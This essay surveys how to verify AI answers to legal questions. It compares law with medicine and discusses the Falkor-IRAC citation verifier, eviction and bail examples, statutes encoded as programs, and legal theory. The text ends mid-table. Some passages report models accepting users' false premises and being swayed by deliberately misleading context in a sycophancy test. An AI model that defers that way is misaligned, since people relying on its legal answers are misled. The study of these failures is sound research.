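# Law as a test case for reliable AI, compared with medicine and finance

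## What it means to verify a legal answer

Lawyers, judges and members of the public now use large language models to research the law and draft legal documents. These systems sometimes hallucinate, or present false content as fact. The best-known legal example is the fabricated citation, a reference to a source that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had filed papers citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Making AI reliable requires a way to tell sound answers from unsound ones, and researchers disagree about which professional field, such as law, medicine or finance, is the best place to develop one.

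*Falkor-IRAC* (Bose, May 2026) describes a prototype for Indian law that rejects a language model's answer unless a checking program can trace its citations through a database of judgments. Bose calls law a demanding test case for such systems because the stakes are high, the material has an explicit structure, and researchers already understand well how AI fails there. The structure is explicit in that courts write down their reasoning, legislatures number their statutes, and judgments cite the precedents they rely on. The three reasons are independent, and each can be read as a modest claim or an ambitious one.

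### The three premises

Legal stakes are high only if a mistake changes what happens to somebody, which it often does. Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025), in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*, think that for many people only healthcare has comparable stakes, since wrong legal advice can end in financial ruin or prison. But the stakes depend more on the particular statement than on law as a whole. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, propose grading legal claims by the harm a mistake would do. A background remark unlikely to change anyone's actions ranks low, while a filing deadline or a statement about custody or immigration status ranks high. High stakes are a reason to want verification, but they don't provide a way to verify an answer.

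Law plainly has explicit structure in the sense that its materials are written, numbered and cross-referenced. But this structure helps a checker only if the text also contains whatever makes an answer right or wrong, and a reader or program can identify it without first exercising legal judgment. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that this condition is met. Courts do not label the binding part of a decision. Legislatures use open terms such as "reasonable" to leave room for the judge. The rules on which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive are often unwritten. The condition probably holds for some parts of the law and fails for others.

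Taranukhin and Shwartz distinguish eight kinds of AI failure, including using law from the wrong place, using law from the wrong date, and going along with a user's false premise. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, Williams (2026) argues that a lawyer deciding how far to rely on a tool also needs to know how often it fails at the task in hand, how badly, and how likely someone is to notice before the harm is done. Williams finds no body of evidence on these points for generative AI in law.

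### The minimum of legal method

A legal answer rests on authority, meaning a source that a court must or may follow. Such sources include statutes, which are laws passed by a legislature; regulations, which are rules that a government body makes under powers granted by statute; and precedents, which are earlier court decisions. In common-law countries such as England, India and the United States, decisions of higher courts generally bind the courts below them within the same jurisdiction, the territory or court system to which a body of law belongs. A decision from another jurisdiction may persuade a judge but is not binding. Continental European systems have no formal rule of binding precedent, though a consistent line of rulings from their superior courts carries great weight.

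The only binding part of a precedent is its holding, which is the legal point the court decided, as distinct from its passing remarks. An authority stops being good law when a legislature repeals or replaces it, or when a court with the power to do so overrules it. Courts normally apply the law that was in force when the events happened, even if it has since changed, so a checker needs to know the date of the events as well as today's date.

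Lawyers often set out an answer in the order issue, rule, application, conclusion (IRAC). The issue is the legal question the facts raise, the rule is the authority that governs it, the application connects the rule to the facts, and the conclusion states the result. Linna and Linna use IRAC only to arrange their material, and note that it has no letter for establishing the facts and that real legal argument is far more complicated. The legal syllogism is similar, in that a general rule and the facts of the case together yield a judgment. According to *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), legal theorists dispute whether judges strictly reason that way. IRAC is still useful to a checker because it separates what they can confirm in a library from what they cannot.

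### Five checks, from cheap to costly

Taranukhin and Shwartz hold that a source warrants a legal claim only if it exists, supports the claim, applies in the context, is current, and has the status that the system gives it (binding, say, and not merely persuasive). Williams draws attention to a further problem, the thing an answer should have contained and did not. Together these yield five checks, here in rough order of cost:

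1. The source exists.
2. It is still good law here, with the rank the answer gives it.
3. It supports the claim that the answer attaches to it.
4. The rule fits the facts.
5. Nothing required is missing.

In a hypothetical case set in October 2026, a private tenant in England whose rent is £1,000 a month owes £3,300. Of this, £600 built up because the housing part of the tenant's universal credit, a state benefit, was not paid. The landlord has served notice under ground 8 of the Housing Act 1988, and the tenant asks an AI system whether the court will have to order eviction. The system answers yes, saying that under ground 8 the court must grant possession once a tenant owes two months' rent.

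A reader can confirm in a minute that the Housing Act exists and contains a ground 8, so the answer passes this check. A program can run the same check and catch fabricated citations, provided its database is complete. Bose notes that a citation missing from the database may still be real.

The answer then fails because its rule is no longer good law. The arrears threshold for private tenants who pay monthly rose from two months' rent to three on 1 May 2026, according to the housing charity Shelter's *What the Renters' Rights Act means for rent arrears evictions*. To catch this, a checker needs a dated copy of the statute or, for a precedent, a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. Most of this work is still looking things up, but not all of it. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial legal research tools and found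 that one, Lexis+ AI, had linked to a real case that no court had overturned. The answer relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, so a citator check on the linked case alone would have missed the problem.

Suppose the system corrects the threshold to three months but adds that ground 8 lets the judge refuse if eviction would be unreasonable. The source is real and current, but it does not support the claim, because ground 8 is mandatory and the court must grant possession once the landlord proves it. The judge has discretion under grounds 10 and 11, which also concern rent arrears. Citing a real source for something it does not support is called misgrounding. Magesh and colleagues consider it potentially more dangerous than an invented case because it is harder to spot. To catch it, somebody has to open the source,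 understand it, judge its authority and compare it with the claim.

Suppose the system now states the threshold correctly and treats the ground as mandatory. It again answers yes, because £3,300 is more than three months' rent. But arrears that arise from unpaid universal credit housing costs do not count towards the threshold, as Shelter's *What the Renters' Rights Act means for possession claims* explains. Excluding the £600 leaves £2,700, so ground 8 fails. Taranukhin and Shwartz give a similar American example. A person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the time to appeal is 30 days. A relevant rule does set 30 days for ordinary civil appeals, but the next provision allows 60 when a federal agency is a party.

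Checking whether a rule fits the facts takes a lot of work because the facts lie outside the legal database and the fit can be a matter of judgment. Linna and Linna argue that someone checking the use of a precedent has to decide whether two cases are alike in legally relevant ways, rather than count similarities. Test designers sometimes leave this step out. *PILOT-Bench* (2026), a set of patent-law tasks organised around IRAC, has no application task because connecting rules to the facts of a case goes beyond the classification that the benchmark measures.

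Finally, the system replies that the countable arrears are £2,700 and that ground 8 therefore does not oblige the court to evict. This is correct, but a tenant who relied on it could still lose the home, because the landlord may also be able to claim on grounds 10 and 11. The tenant should also check the notice, since the minimum period for ground 8 has risen from two weeks to four. Leaving these points out is an error of omission. Williams contrasts it with an error of commission, such as a false quotation, which a reviewer can see in the output and check against the record. The output doesn't show what is missing, so on Williams's account the reviewer can find it only by redoing the work. A checklist written in advance would shorten the search, but somebody has to do the research to write it.

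A small exercise by Taranukhin and Shwartz suggests that checking whether a source is real and on topic is different from checking whether it supports the claim. They wrote six legal questions and three candidate answers to each, then labelled 42 pairs of claim and source. Every answer that recited a default rule cited a real source on the right topic, but many sources supported only a narrower claim than the one in the answer. Because the researchers wrote the answers themselves and made the questions difficult on purpose, the exercise does not show how often real systems fail.

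### What retrieval can and cannot check

The usual engineering response to hallucination is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step selects documents that seem relevant to the user's question and the model answers from them. Magesh and colleagues compare this to letting the model take an open-book exam. RAG makes fabricated citations less frequent, but *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that it cannot guarantee that the authority it finds is controlling, timely or supportive of the claim.

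Part of the reason is that most search systems rank documents by similarity of wording, and an old rule can read almost the same as its replacement. Shelter's *Ground 8 possession*, for instance, gives the threshold for monthly tenants as two months' rent. A system that fetched that page for the tenant above would get the wrong threshold from a genuine document published by a trustworthy organisation.

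Vendors' use of the word "hallucination" can hide this gap. LexisNexis, the maker of Lexis+ AI, has advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues, who count a response as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, say this claim can be true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. The promise therefore covers only the easiest of the five checks, whether the cited document exists.

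### Demanding is not the same as easy to verify

Bose's word "demanding" means that producing a right answer is hard and that mistakes do harm. An answer is easy to verify if it takes little effort to tell whether it is right. The premise about stakes bears on how demanding a field is, while the premises about structure and failure modes bear mainly on how easy its answers are to verify. A very demanding field could still make a poor test, because a high score means little if the people scoring cannot recognise a mistake.

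A mathematical proof can take years to find, but a program can check each step. Koenecke and colleagues do not think legal answers can be checked so easily. They discuss three technical problems: obtaining legal texts, labelling them, and verifying what AI produces from them. They judge verification the hardest and most important, partly because it is difficult to establish ground truth, the answer or fact against which an output is scored, for the most complex legal tasks.

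Some legal tasks may be easier to verify. *Closing the Loop* attributes 28% of malpractice claims to missed deadlines, yet calculating a deadline is purely algorithmic. Under the German Civil Code, for example, a period triggered by an event starts the day after the event. The arithmetic is easy to check once someone has chosen the right rule, but the appeal against the Department of Veterans Affairs shows that the mistake can be in the choice of rule.

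Another way to get both properties is to do the most time-consuming checks in advance. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose freezing the sources as of a stated date and having legally trained reviewers label which authorities support which claims. They estimate that this would take 125 to 250 expert hours for 250 questions in a narrow area of law. That seems manageable, but later checks would still take work, because each new system writes its own answers and somebody has to match those to the sources again.

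These arguments lead to three views of law as a test case. Bose's premises, at their strongest, support the view that written reasons and numbered sources make law an unusually good place to test whether AI can be reliable. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) gives grounds for the opposite view, that law is harder to verify than medicine because legal truth varies with place, date and the rank of the source, while medical claims rest on more stable biological facts. Williams's demand for evidence about each tool on each task suggests a third view, that the task matters more than the field, since spotting an invented case and noticing a missing one are very different tasks, even within one brief.

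## The case for law from written reasons and numbered sources

The best argument for law as a test case is that for some legal claims the text is the ground truth, so they can be checked without an experiment or a later outcome. A statute creates the rule it contains, whereas a medical textbook describes facts about the body that would hold even if nobody had written the book. When a legislature enacts the words "is hereby repealed", those words end the old statute, and anyone who wants to know whether it is still in force can look for them. Precedents work similarly, though less neatly, since a court that overrules a decision normally does so in writing.

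Bose built Falkor-IRAC on the idea that a judgment records a route from a legal question, through statutes and earlier cases, to a conclusion. "Courts are graph traversal engines disguised as prose," Bose writes. If that is right, a program can store the available routes and reject any answer that doesn't follow one.

### How Falkor-IRAC checks an answer

The graph in Falkor-IRAC is a set of points joined by labelled links. The points stand for things such as cases, statutes, numbered sections, legal issues, rules and outcomes. The links show how they relate, such as whether one case cites another, overrules it, or distinguishes it (declines to follow it because the facts differ). A citation link can include the proposition for which the later court cited the earlier case, and each statute and section has a field showing whether it has been repealed.

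The graph also contains procedural events, such as a bail application, a refusal or an appeal. One event can trigger another, sometimes on a condition, or precede it by a number of days. Bose added these because a person who has just lost a bail application mainly wants to know what to do next. The answer depends on the stage the case has reached and cannot be found in a map of which case cites which.

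A language model builds much of the graph by reading each judgment and extracting the issues, rules, citations and events. It is instructed to leave a field empty rather than guess. The system later checks answers against the graph, so any extraction mistake becomes part of the standard for those checks. Bose accepts that extraction adds noise, and reports lower confidence for constitutional judgments, which may decide several overlapping issues.

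The definition of a valid claim is short. Let *G* be the graph and let *c* be a claim that a certain rule, read with a certain precedent, leads from the facts to a stated conclusion. Then

Valid(*c*) = 1 if and only if *G* contains a path that supports *c*.

The path must ground every element of the claim, use the right kinds of link, and avoid overruled cases and repealed statutes. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that have no such path, and the path validity rate is the share of answers in which every citation has one. "Hallucination" is broader here than usual because it includes true claims about cases missing from the graph.

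When a user asks a question, the system searches the graph for relevant cases and ranks them by court authority and date. A language model then writes an answer and is instructed to cite only those cases. A separate component, the Verifier Agent, looks up the citations and returns one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | What the verifier found | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The cited sources are in the graph, with no overruling, repeal or conflict on record | The user gets the answer and its citations |
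| Invalid | No supporting path, for example because a cited case is missing | The model revises, at most twice, and then the system abstains |
| Conflict | Two cited cases disagree and no larger bench has resolved the point | The user gets the answer with both lines of authority and a low confidence rating |
| Stale | A cited statute is marked as repealed | The model revises, at most twice, and then the system abstains |

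When output fails a check, many systems lower a score or prompt the model to criticise its own work. In Bose's approach, the model can generate any output, but the user sees only what passes, Bose arguing that a plausible legal answer that nobody can verify is worse than no answer.

### The bail example

Bose illustrates the process with a person who asks, "My bail application was rejected by the Sessions Court. Can I apply again?" The Sessions Court is a senior district-level criminal court in India, below the High Court.

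The search finds three Supreme Court decisions on bail. It also follows the chain of events from the refusal to a new application in the High Court. The link to that application includes the condition "fresh grounds or changed circumstances". The model answers that the person can apply to the High Court under section 439 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, 1973, but must meet that condition. It cites the Supreme Court of India's *Kalyan Chandra Sarkar vs Rajesh Ranjan Alias Pappu Yadav & Anr* (2004) as authority.

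The verifier then finds that the case is in the graph, that no later case in the graph overrules it, and that section 439 is marked as not repealed. It also finds no conflict between the cited cases, so it returns a verdict of "valid" with a confidence of 1.0.

These look-ups test whether the sources exist and are still good law, but not whether the case supports the claim. The formal definition requires that support, and a diagram in the paper traces a fuller path, through the principle that a second application needs fresh grounds and on to a later case that applied it. But none of the queries printed for the example compares the judgment with the answer.

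Somebody who made the comparison would doubt whether the precedent applies. The case concerned a man accused of conspiracy to murder. A High Court granted him bail on his eighth application there, after it had refused six and the Supreme Court of India had cancelled the bail granted on another. The Supreme Court held that a court granting bail after earlier refusals must consider the grounds of those refusals and give specific reasons for departing from them. That wording is general enough for a lawyer to argue that it covers a first application to a higher court. But Bose's own note describes the case as one about refusal by a "coordinate bench", meaning judges of equal rank, and a Sessions Court ranks below a High Court. Whether the precedent applies to such an application is a legal judgment, and the user cannot tell from a confidence of 1.0 that anyone needs to make it.

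### What the tests covered

The bail example is an illustration, not a test result. When Bose put four bail questions to the working system, all four timed out.

The full test used 51 Supreme Court judgments and ten questions, with a small language model running on an ordinary computer. Seven questions hit the 300-second time limit. Of the other three, one produced an empty answer, one produced a statement that the system could not verify an answer, and one produced an answer with citations. The reported citation accuracy of 100% is based on that one answer, which concerned reinstatement after wrongful dismissal and cited two cases, both in the graph.

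Bose also tested the verifier alone on eight real case names and two invented ones, and it classified all ten correctly. This confirms that the look-up works, but the eight real cases were all in the graph already, so the test did not cover the most likely cause of a false alarm, a genuine case that is missing from the graph. A genuine case under an unfamiliar citation could also cause a false alarm. The query in the bail example searches for "(2004) 7 SCC 528", but the search site Indian Kanoon's copy of the Supreme Court of India's judgment has "2004 (7) SCC 528", along with more than thirty equivalent citations from other series of law reports. Unless the program converts these to one form, it will reject a correct reference.

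Bose presents all this as a check that the parts work together. Bose does not compare the system with ordinary RAG or measure conflict detection, which would require people to label pairs of judgments. The published results come from the first 51 judgments, though the collection has since grown to 388. Slow hardware explains most of the failures, and the numbers are too small to be evidence for or against the idea.

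*LegalGraphRAG* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a checking step is worth having. It describes a system that predicts the charges in a criminal case from a description of the facts. In a preliminary experiment, a standard RAG model given the correct legal material named the right charge 42.8% of the time. Adding six documents that looked relevant but weren't lowered this to 29.8%, and lowered accuracy in naming the applicable statutory articles from 74.7% to 46.8%. So a model that has the right source can still go wrong because of the other documents it is given.

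Chen and colleagues respond with an "Auditor" agent that tests each candidate article against a checklist of conditions, such as whether the defendant is an adult, and discards articles that don't apply. Unlike Falkor-IRAC's verifier, the Auditor checks whether the rule fits the facts, but it relies on an AI agent's judgment.

Bose lists patent analysis, telecoms regulation and clinical guidelines as other candidates for the method, because their governing documents also consist of linked rules and exceptions. If the argument succeeds, it applies to any field with a well-organised rulebook, and law's advantage would be that more of its rules are in that form.

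### A repealed section passes the check

The bail example also contains a plain mistake. India has replaced the 1973 code with the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita. India Code's *The Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, 2023* (2023), an entry in the government's database of legislation, gives the date of enforcement as 1 July 2024, almost two years before Bose's paper. For a person applying now, the verifier should have returned "stale", but it returned "valid" because the graph held an outdated value. Bose evidently knows about the new code, since the paper's plans for future work mention it.

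This mistake gives some support to using law as a test case, because anyone with an internet connection can prove it in a few minutes. The West Bengal Judicial Academy's *Primer on New Criminal Laws* (2024) notified judges of the change before it happened. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Highlights of New Criminal Laws* (2024), an answer to a question in Parliament, lists the bail provisions as sections 478 to 496 of the new code.

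To repair the repeal field, we would need to add a date as well as change "false" to "true". Section 531 of the new code repeals the old one but keeps it in force for any appeal, application, trial, inquiry or investigation that was already pending. A bail application that was before a court on 30 June 2024 therefore stays under section 439. A checker also can't reject every document that mentions the old code, because the Ministry of Law and Justice (2024) has directed that references to it in other legislation now count as references to the new one.

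The question is harder when the police file predates the change but the person applies for bail after it. In July 2024 a judge in Rajasthan held that the old code governed a new petition in an old case, because the investigation was already pending. A judge of the Gauhati High Court, which covers four states in India's north-east, followed that ruling. Another judge of that court disagreed and referred the question upwards. In November two judges settled it for the court in *In Re* (2024). They held that the old code survives only for proceedings that were already pending at the change, so a bail petition filed afterwards comes under the new code, where section 483 replaces section 439. By then the Rajasthan judge had called the July ruling a mistake. The two judges wrote that they found no ambiguity in section 531, although their colleagues had read it in two ways within a month.

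The same judgment reproduces a memorandum that detectives in Assam issued on the day the new code took effect. It includes a small table that gives the applicable codes for each combination of crime date and registration date, which is almost a computer program. But the table assigns the old procedure to any case registered before July 2024, and a program that applied this row to later bail petitions would get them wrong. Comparing dates is mechanical, but the courts took four months to decide whether a bail petition is part of the pending investigation or a new application. A related question, about complaints filed before the change, was still before the Supreme Court in August 2025, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court To Decide If S.223 BNSS Will Apply* (2025).

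### Statutes written as programs

The case for law is stronger where a rule consists mostly of calculation. *AI-Driven Statutory Reasoning via Software Engineering Methods* (Padye, 2024) argues that such a statute can already be treated as a program, since it takes a set of facts and computes a result. The paper's main example is the American standard deduction, a fixed amount that taxpayers subtract from their income before calculating their tax.

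Alice and Bob are married, are both under 65, and file a joint return for 2018 with an adjusted gross income of $216,350. Section 63 of the Internal Revenue Code sets the deduction for a joint return at twice a base amount. One paragraph gives the base amount as $3,000, and a later paragraph replaces that figure with $12,000 for the years in question. As code, the rule for taxpayers under 65 looks like this:

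```python
def taxable_income_2018(income, status):
    base = 12_000                  # s. 63(c)(7) replaces the $3,000 in (c)(2)(C)
    if status == "joint":
        deduction = 2 * base       # s. 63(c)(2)(A)
    elif status == "head of household":
        deduction = 18_000         # s. 63(c)(2)(B), as replaced
    else:
        deduction = base           # s. 63(c)(2)(C)
    return income - deduction
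```

The program returns $192,350 for Alice and Bob. If an AI system answered $204,350, anyone could see that the answer was wrong because the system had not doubled the base amount. Each line of the program cites a numbered provision, so a lawyer who doubts the result can check it line by line.

Treating statutes this way also lets researchers borrow methods for testing software. In mutation testing, the tester deliberately makes a small error in a program and looks for an input on which the right and wrong versions disagree. Padye tried this on a rule that gives a taxpayer an extra deduction for a spouse aged 65 or over, if the taxpayer can also claim an exemption for that spouse. With the exemption condition deleted, a language model had to invent a couple whose result would change. It invented Ellie and Frank, who file separately. Frank is 66 and has an income, so Ellie gets no extra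 deduction for him under the real rule but would under the altered one. A set of such cases would be a good test of an AI system, because each would show whether the system had missed a particular condition.

A harder problem in the same paper is to calculate the 2025 deduction, which takes eight steps. One of them takes an inflation formula from another section and changes a year in it. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 almost always got this wrong, even when told to reason step by step. Claude 3 Opus succeeded once Padye asked it to make one substitution at a time and print the amended statute after each. Both models are long out of date, and so is the answer, since Congress raised the 2025 amount in July 2025. The technique is still useful for verification, because a reader can compare each printed version with the one before it and find the first wrong step.

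Other researchers write the programs by hand. In 2021, Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented Catala, a programming language for statutes. A lawyer and a programmer work through the text together and put each piece of code beside the passage it translates. Statutes tend to give a general rule in one place and exceptions in another, and Catala has the same layout. If two exceptions apply at once and neither has priority, the program stops with an error, much as Bose's verifier reports a conflict. While coding the French rules on family benefits, Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the official implementation. This is probably the best result for the view that legal text can serve as a verification target, because the text was precise enough to expose an error in the state's own software.

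In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), William Jurayj, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme had a language model translate tax problems into formal logic and used a conventional solver for the calculation. Performance improved greatly when they supplied the rules already written as programs, along with examples of how to translate the facts. The tax problems came from SARA, a collection based on the US tax code. It was released in 2020 with a hand-written program designed to solve all of them, and few professional fields have an answer key of that quality.

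The weak point of the program above is that it takes the taxpayer's status as given. A head of household is, roughly, an unmarried person who pays more than half the cost of a home where a child or other dependant lives for more than half the year. A child who is away at school or in hospital can still count as living there if the absence is temporary. Somebody has to decide whether it is temporary before the program can compute the deduction, and $6,000 of the deduction depends on that decision. Padye states that the method assumes the facts are known and does not interpret ambiguous terms.

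Code can also give a definite answer where the law may not have one. For a married couple with an income of $20,000, the program returns a taxable income of minus $4,000. Padye, who is not a lawyer, noticed that section 63 seems to allow negative taxable income and knew of no rule against it. He also found the term "negative taxable income" in a tax authority publication, though in a different context. The arithmetic is correct, but whether a court would accept the result is a legal question that the program can't settle.

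### Whether judges reason the way they write

Bose treats a judgment as evidence of how the judge reached the decision. The American legal realists denied this. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in 1929 that after studying a case he waited for a hunch about the right result, then wrote the opinion to justify it. Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a judge, argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that judges usually start from a conclusion and work backwards to premises that support it. If they were right, courts publish justifications without recording the reasoning that produced their decisions.

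The usual reply is that how a judge reaches a decision is separate from what makes it legally acceptable. A mathematician may guess a theorem from a picture, but other mathematicians check the proof. Similarly, on this view, law requires a public justification, so that is what should be verified.

The case cited in the bail example illustrates the reply. The High Court had granted bail in an order that made no finding on allegations that the accused was threatening witnesses. Counsel for the accused argued that the High Court had considered the allegations and dismissed them as frivolous. The Supreme Court of India did not accept that unwritten reasoning was enough. It held that the High Court should have given at least a provisional finding, because an appeal court has "every right to know the basis" on which a lower court grants bail.

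Falkor-IRAC does not depend on Bose's claim about how judges think. Its definition of validity requires a supporting path in the graph, whether or not any judge ever followed that path. A legal realist could therefore accept the verifier and still reject Bose's claim.

The reply is weaker for other purposes. It defends a checker that tests whether an answer is legally sound, but someone waiting for a bail hearing may care more about what this judge will do, and if the realists are right, published reasons are a poor guide to that. Frank also stressed that much depends on the facts, and that trial judges and juries have wide freedom to choose which witnesses to believe. An opinion presents the facts as the judge found them. A judge who began with the result can select facts that make the rule fit, and a program that reads only the opinion, without the evidence, will find no flaw in the reasoning.

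### Decisions without reasons

Many legal decisions come with no reasons. A jury in an English or American criminal trial normally answers guilty or not guilty without explaining why, and both countries restrict later inquiry into what the jurors discussed. Most civil claims settle before judgment, often on confidential terms. Most criminal convictions in the United States follow a guilty plea. The US Supreme Court refuses the great majority of requests to hear a case, normally without giving reasons.

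Even with these, a checker can test whether the court had the power to make the order, whether a sentence exceeds the statutory maximum, or whether a deadline had passed. Sometimes the lack of reasons is itself an error that a checker could flag. The Supreme Court of India held in the same bail case that an order granting bail on a serious charge must indicate why, and that one without reasons shows a failure to apply the mind. But it added that the reasons need not discuss the evidence in detail, so even an order that complies may give a checker little to check.

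Reasoned judgments are also an unrepresentative sample of disputes. The American scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that parties who can both predict the result have good reason to settle, so the cases that go to judgment are more likely to be uncertain. A graph built from judgments will tend to lack the routine matters that bring most people to a lawyer. Bose's graph is narrower still because it leaves out district court decisions and unreported orders, which would normally include the Sessions Court's refusal at the start of the bail example.

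## The case against law from changing and conflicting authority

A written rule settles a question only if the reader knows it is the right rule. Molfetta and colleagues base the opposing view on this. They contrast legal knowledge, which they call a "social construct", with the mostly stable physical reality behind medicine. A legal claim is therefore true only for a certain place and date, and only if no higher-ranking source contradicts it.

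The view combines this claim about law with the claim that language models are bad at working out which authority applies. The two need separate evidence, because the claim about law could still be true even if models became very good at this.

### Place, date and rank

Linna and Linna explain that a court's power to hear a case is separate from the law it must apply. A Finnish judge may have jurisdiction over a dispute but have to decide it under Spanish law. The EU has one regulation on jurisdiction and another on the applicable law, plus optional procedures for small claims and payment orders with their own jurisdiction rules. Some of these rules leave the choice of court to national law, and Finland sends cases under both optional procedures only to the Helsinki District Court. Much of this can be looked up, but some of the deciding facts, such as where a person habitually resides, leave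 room for judgment. A checker may then have to settle an arguable point before knowing which country's statutes to consult.

The answer to a legal question can also depend on when the events happened. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested language models on 312 questions of German law in which the date decides the answer. In one, a police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol on 3 March 2017 and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although a judge is on duty. The order was unlawful, but since 24 August 2017 the police have had the power to order such samples themselves in drink-driving cases, so a model that applies the current text gets the answer wrong. In another question, a tenant objects to a notice of termination by email in February 2025. The objection is valid only because a change that took effect on 1 January had removed the need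 for a handwritten signature.

Models that answered from memory did badly on amendments made after their training. Web search helped inconsistently, and it biased models towards newer law on questions governed by older law. Prior and colleagues got much better results by extracting the date of the facts and giving the model only the versions in force on that date. Engineering can therefore solve part of the problem, provided that someone keeps a dated archive. The UK, Australia and Canada publish past versions of statutes by date, according to *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai law. Germany has no official machine-readable archive of this kind, and Prior and colleagues relied on a privately run website.

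Compiling an archive introduces mistakes. Legislatures often publish an amendment as an instruction to replace certain words, and somebody has to apply it to the old text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a finding that language models did this exactly right for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. A checker that relied on these texts would treat their mistakes as law.

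How much this matters depends on how fast the law changes. *NitiBench+* reports that two years after an earlier Thai benchmark was released, 2.3% of its citations to corporate and commercial law no longer matched the current text. But 25% of the sections it cited had changed at some point in their history. A slightly outdated archive is therefore usually adequate for questions about recent events, but relying on today's text for events of twenty years ago is much riskier.

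Medicine also changes, more than the contrast with law suggests. Prior and colleagues cite a study by Vladika and others in which eight models often gave outdated answers to medical questions whose accepted answer had changed with new evidence. But when a trial shows that a treatment does not work, a checker can discard the old advice because it was always wrong. After a legislature amends a statute, the old answer is still right for events before the amendment, so the checker has to keep every version.

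Law has an advantage here too, because a statute normally changes on a stated date, while a medical belief goes out of date with no identifiable day. *LexKairos* (2026) tests whether a model can give the date a version of a statute took effect and identify the version in force at a given time. Anyone with the archive can check the answers. Having to check dates makes legal verification take longer, but it makes the result unclear only in cases like the Indian bail petitions, where judges disagreed about which date counted.

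Rank creates a different problem, because a source can be genuine, current and on topic and still be overridden by another source. Linna and Linna list several of the ranking rules. Constitutions and treaties prevail over ordinary statutes. An EU regulation applies directly, while a directive affects how courts read national legislation. A special law, such as a consumer protection act, displaces the general law of sales, but often only in part, and legislators often save words by making the general law apply "where applicable". Medicine also ranks its evidence, and doctors trust a large trial over a single case report, but the case report may turn out to be right. In law, the ranking partly determines whether a claim is true, because a decree that conflicts with the constitution has to give way however sensible it is.

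### Open texture and right answers

The answers to some legal questions are hard to check even when everyone agrees on the place, the date and the rank of the source. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why, using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a family car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, and rereading the rule won't help. Hart called this feature of general rules their open texture. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and until an unforeseen one turns up, they have not decided what they want, such as how much quiet in the park they would give up so that children can play.

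Hart held that the judge has to choose in such a case. He did not think that all law was like this, and he criticised writers who did. But if he is right about these cases, they have no ground truth until a court rules, and a test that marks one answer as correct is scoring a guess about what a court will do.

The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that judges are free to choose when no rule settles a case. In "The Model of Rules" (1967), he discussed *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a young man who had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills, read literally, gave him the property, but the court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin concluded that law contains principles as well as rules, and that both bind judges. In "Hard Cases" (1975), he imagined a superhuman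 judge, Hercules, who finds the answer that best fits and justifies all of the settled law. Dworkin held that one of the parties is entitled to that answer, even if ordinary lawyers disagree about what it is.

If Dworkin is right, hard cases have a ground truth, but that is of limited help to a checker. In "No Right Answer?", an essay from the late 1970s, he argued that a legal claim can be true even though nobody can demonstrate it to the satisfaction of every competent lawyer. Whoever scores the test therefore has to work out the answer as Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, would, but with ordinary abilities. The dispute between Hart and Dworkin also affects how we should read a disagreement between a model and the answer key. On Hart's view, both answers may be acceptable, so a test that accepts only one is badly designed, whereas Dworkin would say that at most one is right, though it could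 be the model's. How often lawyers agree is a separate, empirical question.

A court must also give judgment even where the law has a gap, as Linna and Linna note, whereas a doctor may write "cause unknown". The law reports therefore contain many definite rulings on previously unsettled points, such as the Gauhati High Court's ruling on bail petitions. A checker can now look up the answer for that court, but a checker that rejected either side's reading before the ruling would have treated as settled a point the court had not yet decided.

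### A test with EU acts and medical exams

Molfetta and colleagues also tested their view by experiment. They built 1,127 multiple-choice questions from EUR-Lex, the official database of European Union law. Each question asks about the legal effect of one EU act on another. The questions cover seven types of effect in equal numbers, including explicit repeal, implicit repeal, correction and extension to new situations, and the acts date from 1953 to 2025. A language model wrote the questions, and three other models audited a sample of 100. For the comparison with medicine, the researchers used MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, most of which describe a patient.

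Seven models answered under three conditions. In the first, they worked from memory. In the second, they also received valid context, which for law was the text of the two acts. In the third, they received context that another model had altered to imply a wrong answer. The instructions warned that the material might be incomplete or misleading. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Law, from memory | Law, valid context | Law, misleading context | Medicine, from memory | Medicine, valid context | Medicine, misleading context |
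|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
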